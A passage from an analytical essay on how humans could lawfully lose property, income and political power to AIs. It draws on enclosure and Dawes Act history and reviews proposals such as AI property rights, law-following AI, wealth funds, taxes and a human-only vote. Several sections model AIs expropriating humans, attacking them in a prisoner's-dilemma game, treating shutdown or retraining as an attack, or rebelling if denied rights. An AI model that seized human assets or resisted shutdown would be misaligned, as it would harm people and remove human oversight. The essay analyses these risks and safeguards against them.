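Much of the 6.8 million acres whose rules changed stayed with the same owners in a new layout. Historians disagree about how much the poor lost. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, in *The Village Labourer* (1911), described enclosure as a disaster for them. Chambers and Mingay replied in *The Agricultural Revolution* (1966) that the commissioners generally respected legal claims and that enclosed farms often needed more workers. Neeson's *Commoners* (1993) found that common rights had mattered to many families in Northamptonshire and that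 small owners there often sold their land around the time of enclosure. Historians also disagree about whether enclosure made farming much more productive. Robert Allen, in *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992), argued that it mostly shifted income from farmers to landlords through higher rents, but some later work finds substantial gains in crop yields.

Even on the kinder view, the law compensated people for their titles but not their livelihoods. In Sen's terms, a labourer with a cow on the common could lose an entitlement to milk without losing any property that a court would recognise. Many humans would be in a similar position if they lived on customary jobs or public services in an AI-run economy.

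### Allotment under the Dawes Act

Native American tribes had a stronger legal position than English cottagers, because many held their land under treaties with the United States. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it. The government could buy the leftover land, which it called surplus, and open it to settlers. Many of the act's supporters believed that private farms would make Indians prosperous.

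Tribes and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, they had lost about 90 million of those acres, or 65%. They lost around 60 million acres as surplus land or through related cessions. Most of the rest, about 27 million acres, had first gone to individual Indians, who then lost it through sales, debts and unpaid taxes. A 1906 law sped this up by letting officials end the trust early for owners they considered competent. These owners could then sell their land but also had to pay tax on it, and officials sometimes ended a trust against the owner's wishes.

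A transfer of land could be lawful even if the agreement behind it was dishonest. Under an 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche, no further sale of their reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. When the government later claimed to have an agreement, Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, arguing that its negotiators had misled people and collected too few signatures. The Supreme Court upheld the transfer in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). It declined to examine the alleged fraud because it held that Congress could override the treaty anyway.

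Other losses resulted from plain crimes. In *And Still the Waters Run* (1940), the historian Angie Debo documented how guardians, lawyers and officials in Oklahoma, where Congress had imposed allotment through separate laws, used forgery, kidnapping and corrupt guardianships to strip Indians of land and oil. The tribes were also on reservations largely because of earlier wars and threats of war. No one can reliably divide the 90 million acres into lawful and criminal losses, so the total can't measure what lawful rule changes did on their own.

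Historians disagree about how far reformers' ideals, rather than settlers' demand for land, explain the policy. They also disagree about how much difference the act made, since reservations had been shrinking quickly before 1887. The economist Leonard Carlson found that Indian farming grew on reservations before allotment and declined afterwards, which suggests that the policy failed even at its stated aim of promoting farming.

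Most of the people who lost land in these two cases couldn't vote for the legislature that changed the rules. The winners were human, so neither case shows that AIs would behave the same way. But a legislature can clearly take land from one group on a very large scale while everyone else keeps trusting property law.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs couldn't expropriate humans so safely. He wants AIs with consistent long-term goals to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own any kind of property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the podcast host Filan asked what humans would own in that world. Assadi said they could own anything except AIs, and compared the change to the end of slavery. His plan to protect human property therefore begins with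 a rule change that ends people's ownership of AIs.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks other Americans hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because everyone else would start to wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they own have little reason to work or invest, so even those who kept everything would find less to buy.

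He points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and seized grain from peasants. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the combined population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60%. Those figures probably overstate the effect of the seizures, because Russia had just fought a world war and was in a civil war. But Lenin's government did retreat from the policy within a few years.

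Assadi then imagines several generations of AI, with weak A models, better B models and excellent C models. Humans no longer do useful work and live on their investments. If the AIs take everything from humans because humans are useless, the A models will notice that newer models are about to make them useless too, and that the same rule would let other AIs take their savings. They therefore have a selfish reason to defend the property of idle humans. The C models might be safe, but they employ and trade with AIs that aren't. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could refuse to work for the same wages, which might cost the strongest ones more than they gained from taking human property.

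The idea can be put in numbers. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and AIs seize it and share it out in proportion to what they already have. This multiplies each AI's wealth by 1/(1 − h). Suppose it also adds a probability p that the same AI later loses everything. On average the seizure pays only if

(1 − p) / (1 − h) > 1

which is true when p is less than h. If humans own half of everything, an AI that cares only about its average wealth should accept an added risk of up to 50%. If humans own 1%, an added risk of just over 1% is enough to put it off. Fear of precedent would therefore protect humans best when they had little left to take. That fits Barnett's prosperous world, in which humans live well on a tiny share.

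Assadi's argument holds only if there are many kinds of AI and none could take over alone. If a single system, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrew the rest of the economy, nobody could threaten it. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%. He expects AIs to join the economy gradually instead, because they are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so they will work with humans under human law for a long time. He told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery would be perhaps 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and maybe twice that if they didn't.

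### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, supports similar rights for a different reason. Its game-theoretic model starts from today's law, under which AIs are property. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and an attack by humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters:

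| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

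A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small contracts, though, such as one that exchanges computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a surprise attack. Peace is then the best choice for either side as long as it expects the other to keep trading. A side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first, so Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early to show that they intend to cooperate.

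In the model, a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Without this assumption, there could be no number of deals that is enough, although a footnote suggests that dropping it would generally just increase the number needed. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, the AI would have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year. A patient AI might easily meet that condition.

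A bigger problem is that humans must still have something to sell. If an AI expects only 1,000 more useful deals, trade is worth 3,000 to it, less than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights would not keep humans safe once human labour had no value, and that trade in resources would help only until the resources had changed hands. Like Noah Smith, they hope comparative advantage will keep human work valuable for a long time.

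They argue that humans couldn't credibly promise AIs a bare right not to be switched off. Keeping the promise would burden humans and bring them nothing in return, so AIs would expect them to break it. This reasoning is discouraging for humans who don't work and live on payments from an AI economy, because the AIs paying them would be in much the same position.

Assadi's argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require humans to sell anything. In his account, AIs respect human property because of what other AIs would conclude if they didn't. If human labour does become worthless, humans would have to rely on this argument.

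### Could AIs draw a line around humans?

Filan doubted that the A models would see themselves in the humans' place. He suggested that AIs could cut out everyone who does nothing and keep everyone who does at least something useful. Assadi replied that an A model which is useful today will later be idle, in the same position as the humans. This is a good answer if the law takes property from anyone who is idle, but a weaker one if the law takes property only from humans, because idle AIs would then keep theirs.

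Societies have denied property rights to one group for long periods while keeping them secure for others. Until Parliament reformed the law in 1870 and 1882, an English husband generally became the owner of his wife's money and goods when they married. English property was very secure by the standards of the time, and the rule gave men no reason to fear for their own because it applied only to wives. In 1913 California barred most Asian immigrants from owning farmland. The ban lasted until 1952 and caused no panic among white farmers.

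Assadi's post considers a rule that gives property rights only to AIs. He replies that most of the countless ways to divide the world never lead to war, and that alliances might just as well mix humans and AIs. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs more dangerous, just as slave societies gave slaves a common enemy. This is a fair point about war, but a lawful rule change needs only a legislative majority, and legislatures have often singled out groups they had no intention of fighting.

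Filan also pointed out that humans mostly ignore animals' interests. Assadi thinks humans don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. If people could talk to ants, he said, they could pay the ants to clean the insides of pipes. Filan answered that pigs do seem to understand not wanting to die, and people eat them without worrying about the example this sets for AIs. Assadi said that animals don't respect such a norm themselves, and that most people have never considered how a future AI might judge them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan has the impression that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most still eat meat. If so, fear of setting a bad precedent has only a modest effect even on people who think about it professionally.

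AIs might also exclude humans because the AIs had developed ways of cooperating that humans couldn't learn. Assadi compares this to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart, because both started out under the same property law and he understands enough of it to take part. The comparison is convincing about theft, but street vendors do lose out to rule changes. In 1983 New York City capped food cart permits, and for decades new vendors had to wait years for a permit or rent one illegally.

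Even if most AIs would leave humans alone, a single exception might weaken the norm. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of expropriating someone, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. He said the United States should likewise have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land in the early 19th century.

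He considers the removal of the Cherokee irrational as well as unjust, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. He thinks total expropriation is rare, and most likely when a much stronger society suddenly meets a weaker one that doesn't share its laws, as in Tasmania in the 19th century. The Dawes Act fits this pattern less well, because the Indians who received plots held them under American law, and many lost them through American courts and tax offices. But they had entered that legal system as a conquered people, whereas in Assadi's plan AIs would join one that humans had built.

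### Taxes and other small steps

Assadi's argument is mostly about total expropriation, and he doesn't claim that partial expropriation is always irrational. He told Filan that Thomas Jefferson's policy towards the Indians made economic sense, without claiming it was just. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming, after which they might need only a tenth of their land. The government would then get the rest through what Assadi called a semi-coerced sale. The Dawes Act was a later version of much the same idea.

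Filan asked whether humans might therefore keep their lives but lose something like 10% of their property in a war. Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs had no property rights. He expects AIs to end up with most property in any case by earning higher wages and investing them, so they would have no reason to fight for it. He also expects some people to have their property seized in future wars and revolutions. He didn't say whether fear of precedent would stop AIs from taxing or regulating humans a little more each year.

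It probably wouldn't stop taxation in general. Assadi describes property rights in the Nordic countries as extremely secure, and those countries have some of the highest taxes in the world. Investors there can predict what they will owe and plan around it. But a predictable tax can take almost as much as a seizure if it lasts. An extra 2% annual tax on human wealth, with no growth to offset it, would remove 64% of that wealth in 50 years and 87% in a century, without giving other owners reason to panic on any particular day.

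AIs would share some human interests here. A model that expected to retire on its savings would oppose a heavy tax on idle wealth, whoever owned it. If AI politics were mainly about such questions, humans with investments could have powerful AI allies.

Humans would have fewer allies on anything only living bodies need. AIs don't eat, so a retired AI has no reason to fear a law that turns wheat fields over to solar panels or gives a river to industry. It could support such a law and still defend private property in every other respect. Assadi's argument is therefore more reassuring about human shareholdings than about the farmland case, where a few changes to land-use rules could be enough to harm people.

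### Would AI markets need human owners?

Property law gives people a reason to work and settles who may use what. Filan pointed out that if humans do no useful work, AIs lose no production by removing humans' incentive to work. A factory would keep running if AIs seized the 1% of its shares that humans owned. Assadi accepts that AIs might need nothing from humans, but he thinks the damage would come from lost trust, since a seizure might disrupt capital markets in general.

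How much trust AIs would lose by confiscating human assets depends on how closely human and AI finances are linked. If humans and AIs held shares through the same funds, borrowed from the same banks and used each other's debts as collateral, AIs would struggle to confiscate human assets without hurting some AIs too. They could do it with much less harm to AIs if records showed exactly which assets belonged to humans.

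AIs could also avoid most of the damage by paying for what they took. Investors don't usually flee a country because it buys land for a railway at the market price, and English landowners didn't lose faith in property when Parliament abolished common rights in exchange for plots. If AIs wanted human farmland, they could have a legislature order its sale at that day's price. Other AIs would see that owners still received full value. The humans would have the money, but it would buy less food each year as prices rose.

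## Which safeguards work when no law is broken?

Nobody broke the law in the farmland purchases, so neither perfect policing nor perfectly law-abiding AIs would have stopped them. Requiring AIs to obey the law can prevent this kind of displacement only if the law already protects people from it.

### AIs that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that work loyally for whoever employs them but refuse to do anything illegal. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". The law now gives duties only to humans and their organisations, so they want it to give AI agents their own duties, about as broad as those humans have. They worry most about AIs that work for governments, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. Under their proposal, a government would have to test how reliably an agent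 follows the law before giving it a sensitive job. They are less sure what to require of private companies in advance.

Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and automation removes this check on governments. Law-following AIs would restore it by refusing such orders too. They would also refuse to take part in bribery and price-fixing, which could otherwise speed up the growth of AI wealth.

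But O'Keefe and colleagues set economic displacement aside at the start. They think it deserves serious attention, but their article is about risks to life, liberty and the rule of law. They don't claim that following the law will always be enough. One of their footnotes says that American law imposes no general duty to avoid unintentionally causing others economic loss, which helps explain why their proposal would do little about displacement. A shop that wins its neighbour's customers by charging less owes the neighbour nothing, and an AI that did the same to every worker in a country would owe them nothing either.

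*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider research programme in which AIs would follow the law, use lawyers' methods to interpret vague instructions, and have relationships shaped by legal concepts with the people they work for. One such concept is fiduciary duty, which requires someone who manages another person's affairs to act in that person's interest. An AI fund manager with this duty would have to disclose conflicts of interest and couldn't quietly keep most of the returns. The duty would protect the client, but not a tenant whose rent rises because the client is buying land.

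Kolt, Caputo and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, meaning that safe AI needs it but also needs more. They see an advantage in the standard updating automatically whenever a legislature amends or repeals a law. This helps humans only while the legislature answers to them. Otherwise, AIs would enforce a harmful new rule as faithfully as the protection it replaced. Kolt and colleagues ask whether an aligned AI should uphold a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to get it changed. They don't settle the question, but one response they consider is to align AIs with international human rights as well as national law.

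In his own article, Kolt warns that billions of law-abiding AIs could make decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. Schneier expected it to find loopholes, some beyond human understanding. This AI would obey the law, but its goal would give it a reason to look for every lawful way of taking wealth from people.

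### The price of an income for everyone

If obedience isn't enough, people need some other assurance that they can afford to live. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and there are about 8.3 billion people. The share of output needed to pay everyone the same income is

income per person × population / world output

| Income for every person | Share of today's output | Share of ten times today's output |
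|---|---|---|
| $3 a day | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| $10 a day | 25% | 2.5% |
| $40 a day | 101% | 10% |

At $40 a day, the payments would come to slightly more than everything the world produces today, but only about a tenth of what it would produce after tenfold growth. These figures overstate the cost, since many people would return their payment in taxes. Topping up only the incomes of the poor would cost less.

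The cost would rise if land and energy became more expensive. If they make up a tenth of living costs and their prices rise tenfold, what $10 buys today would cost $19, and paying for it would take 4.8% of the larger output. Even if every necessity became ten times as expensive, the share would only return to 25%, within the range that developed countries already spend on social programmes.

Cost is unlikely to stop an AI economy from supporting humans who own no property, and it isn't the main obstacle to ending extreme poverty now. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and giving each of them $3 a day would take about 0.7% of world output. This doesn't happen, largely because these people have no vote in the countries with most of the money and nothing those countries badly need. Humans without property could be in the same position in an AI economy, however rich it became.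 A safeguard therefore has to pay people and also make the payments hard for anyone to stop.

### Who controls the capital?

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals for sharing wealth by how much control they give people over capital. A universal basic income gives people cash, but they can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and receive dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals, who vote and receive the dividends themselves. Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen machines with a "kill switch", which would let people shut down some production, much as striking workers do.

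A basic income would be the simplest way to provide subsistence, but a legislature could end it by passing a budget. Governments might stop supporting people they no longer need, but Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries still support many people whose labour has little market value. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces opposition from other taxpayers, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. This is a good answer to cheating by individuals, but a weaker one if the main taxpayers, human or AI, agree to stop paying and have the votes to change the law.

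Politicians and companies have shown more interest in public wealth funds. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed one that would be partly funded by AI companies and pay returns to American citizens, according to Fortune (2026). In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would go much further. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms, payable in shares. The bill's fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

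OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed that six large companies each give the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that this would raise about $800 billion, or about $2,300 per American. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% a year, it would receive $1.4 trillion over ten years, or about $400 per American per year, and the fund would then be empty. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion, nearly $400,000 per Norwegian, and contributes more to the national budget than oil earnings do.

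Whether a fund can protect the human share of capital depends on how much it reinvests. Suppose it starts with 20% of all capital, every investment returns 25% a year and all other owners reinvest everything. If the fund pays out its whole return, it owns only about 0.3% of all capital after 20 years. If it pays out two percentage points of the return and reinvests the other 23, it still owns about 15%. Its payments are much smaller at first, but after about 12 years they are larger than they would have been if it had paid out everything.

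A sovereign fund also adds little to people's political influence if they don't control the state. Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament even though the country has a fund that Hill and Menke put at close to $1 trillion. Public ownership may even weaken regulation, because a government that owns part of a company loses money if it restricts what the company can do. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation.

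Two promises from October 2026 show the difference between money and control. Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and might add 2% each time its value rose by 50%, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). But the company would own the fund, so the public would have no vote over the shares and no right to a payment. On Trammell and Ho's scale, this is close to philanthropy, which gives people the least control. Elon Musk promised every child in America a share of SpaceX, which could make them owners, but each would hold only about $147 of stock.

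Individual ownership is harder for a government to take back, but people can sell what they own. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them for a little cash or lost them in failed investment funds, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. Trammell and Ho note that a scheme could forbid sales. The Dawes Act did so, but within twenty years Congress began letting officials lift the ban.

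Trammell and Ho also ask why the state shouldn't just hand out cash and let people buy shares. One reason is that people used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that widespread ownership protects everyone, not only shareholders, from a few very powerful owners. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that ordinary savers can't, which would help with one of the main weaknesses of index funds.

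Nearly all these plans would pay only the citizens of one rich country. A fund for Americans would do nothing for a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost their job to an American company's AI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the solutions must ultimately be global, but the fund it proposes would be American.

### Taxes, land and food

Taxes on AI income can pay for any of these schemes, and they can stop the human share from falling towards zero if people invest enough of the money. Many governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, so they would first have to change what they tax. According to *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence*, OpenAI's paper suggests shifting from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and adding a "robot tax" on companies that save money by replacing workers.

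AI companies could respond by moving their profits to countries with lower taxes. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules. Governments can cooperate on taxes, but a powerful country can win an exemption for its own firms.

Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. A tax on land rents would also raise the most money when tenants were in the most danger. In the earlier example, a tenant whose income grows more slowly than the rent on the land that feeds them can't afford to eat after about 60 years. If the government took half the rent and gave it to the tenant, that would delay the point to about 70 years, because the other half would still outgrow their income. Even taking 90% would delay it only to about 95 years. Only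 a claim to the plot itself, or to everything it earns, would protect the tenant indefinitely.

Governments could guarantee such claims directly, by promising people a quantity of food or energy rather than a sum of money. India's food security law of 2013 entitles up to two-thirds of the population to cheap grain, which the government later made free. Most of these people get 5 kg a month, about a quarter of the calories an adult needs. If the price of grain doubles, the government pays more but people still receive 5 kg.

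The government must still get the grain from somewhere, so it could reserve farmland and water for growing food, which would prevent the farmland case. Cropland covers only about 12% of the world's land, so AIs would have plenty left for data centres and solar panels, including deserts that are useless for farming. The policy would cost more in places where industry badly wanted the water. It is probably the cheapest protection against starvation, but it would not stop humans from losing their economic share, and a legislature could always rezone the fields.

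### A vote that only humans hold

Most of these protections need a legislature that answers to humans. A constitution could help by reserving the vote for humans and entrenching that rule, which means making it hard to change.

The usual way to entrench a rule is to require a large majority to amend it, but this gives little protection once AIs can vote. In the earlier example, AI voters double in number every year and match human voters after 7.4 years. If they all vote together, they have a two-thirds majority after 8.4 years and three-quarters after nine. Raising the threshold from a half to three-quarters therefore delays them by only about 19 months. If AIs never get the vote, they can change the rule only by persuading humans.

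Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Germany's protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy this way. But such a ban works only if courts enforce it. Honduras limited presidents to one term and banned amendments to that limit. In 2015 its supreme court set the limit aside, and the sitting president won a second term in a disputed election two years later.

Exactly what the constitution protects also matters. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend it pays residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. In India, the Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that parliament could not remove the constitution's basic structure by amendment, but it later upheld the amendment that ended payments to the former princes. Humans who depended on a payment would want the constitution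 to protect both their vote and the payment.

An entrenched constitution would make law-following AI much more useful. If the constitution guaranteed people food and a vote, AIs that respected it would refuse to help a government deny them either. But they would presumably also follow a court that reinterpreted the guarantee. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change how every law-following AI behaves, and suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

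Even a protected vote can lose its influence if politicians can't understand the laws that AIs write for them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues suggest limiting the role of AIs in lawmaking, so that humans still make the important decisions and can step in when necessary. This would slow legislation, and busy legislators might still approve whatever the AI proposed.

### Limits on what AIs own and decide

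A complete ban on AI ownership would keep the human economic share at 100% by definition. It would have to cover companies with no human owners, and the personhood bans in Idaho and Utah don't clearly cover them. The ban wouldn't help people who own nothing, because a few humans could still hold all the wealth.

Rules could preserve human control by reserving certain decisions for people. For example, a law could require a person to approve the sale of a water supply or an order to use force. These rules would work best for rare, important decisions, because companies will try harder to avoid a limit the more it costs them.

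### AIs that care about people

An AI that cared about human welfare might refuse to buy the farmland even though the law allowed it. Of the safeguards here, only such care could keep working after humans had lost the power to enforce anything. It could also protect people in situations that no legislator had foreseen.

However, developers can't yet reliably give AIs the values they intend. O'Keefe and colleagues also prefer law to values as the standard for AI behavior, because a few companies would otherwise choose the values for everyone. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after Google tried to make its pictures more varied. This objection is strong for disputed political questions but much weaker for the view that AIs should not leave people to starve, which hardly anyone would contest.

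Competition might also favour AIs that care less about humans, since they would have more to reinvest. This effect could be small if caring AIs gave away only a small share of their income. Suppose a selfish AI's wealth grows by 25% a year, and a caring AI is identical except that it gives 2.5% of its income to humans. After 50 years, the caring AI would still be 78% as rich as the selfish one. If it gave away half its income instead, it would be less than 1% as rich.

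Even kind AIs might leave humans with no political influence. In Hyperdimensional, Ball compares people in such a world to passengers in a very nice car who can't choose where it goes. He argues that a citizen doesn't lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgement, and sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. AIs would therefore have to respect both human decisions and human welfare, which would sometimes conflict.

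### Competition, repeal and fairness

Countries that limit AI may fall behind countries that don't. Suppose two economies start at the same size, but one restricts AI heavily and grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 10%. After 30 years the second is four times as large, and its companies could lawfully buy much of what the first produces. If the restrictions reduce growth by only one percentage point, to 9%, the second economy is only 1.3 times as large. Slower growth is therefore a serious objection to requiring human approval for every business decision, but not to reserving farmland or paying everyone $10 a day. Countries could also agree to adopt the same limits, though the minimum tax shows how such agreements can weaken.

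Lawful repeal is harder to guard against, because no safeguard made by law is permanent. When a safeguard is adopted probably matters more than how it is worded. Workers still receive more than half of all income in the United States, and governments still need them, so people can bargain now for protections they might not be able to win later. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create new ways of sharing control over machines, but warn that the politically feasible options may start to shrink. Acting early is also risky, because a country could entrench a bad rule before anyone knows what an AI economy is like.

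Restrictions might also wrong AIs, if their interests matter morally, and give them a reason to rebel. A total ban on property is the worst on both counts. An AI that can own nothing has little to lose by fighting, which is partly why Salib and Goldstein favour private-law rights for AIs. Kolt warns, however, that AIs might use such rights to shape the law for their own ends, as some corporations have. A modest tax is much easier to defend, because humans already accept taxes themselves and an AI that kept 95% of its income would have plenty to lose in a war.

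The human-only vote is the hardest to justify, because it could permanently exclude beings who have to obey the law. One compromise would be to let AIs vote but give humans a veto over changes to their own protections. The US Constitution protects small states in a similar way, since no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, even though California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming. A human veto would let AIs influence most laws without letting them vote away people's food, property or the veto itself.

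| Safeguard | Economic share | Political weight | Subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Stops only illegal gains | Helps prevent coups | Only if the law guarantees it |
| Basic income | Helps a little | No | Yes, until repealed |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Yes, if it reinvests enough | Only if citizens control the state | Yes, if it pays the poor |
| Universal basic capital | Yes, if people can't sell | Some, through shareholder votes | Yes, if the stakes are large enough |
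| Taxes on AI income | Yes, if humans invest the money | No | Yes, if it goes to the poor |
| Claims on food, land and energy | Very little | No | Yes, most directly |
| Human-only vote or veto | Indirectly | Stops AIs from outvoting humans | Indirectly |
| Limits on AI ownership and decisions | Yes | Partly | No |
| AIs that care about people | Possibly | Only if they respect human decisions | Yes, if the training works |
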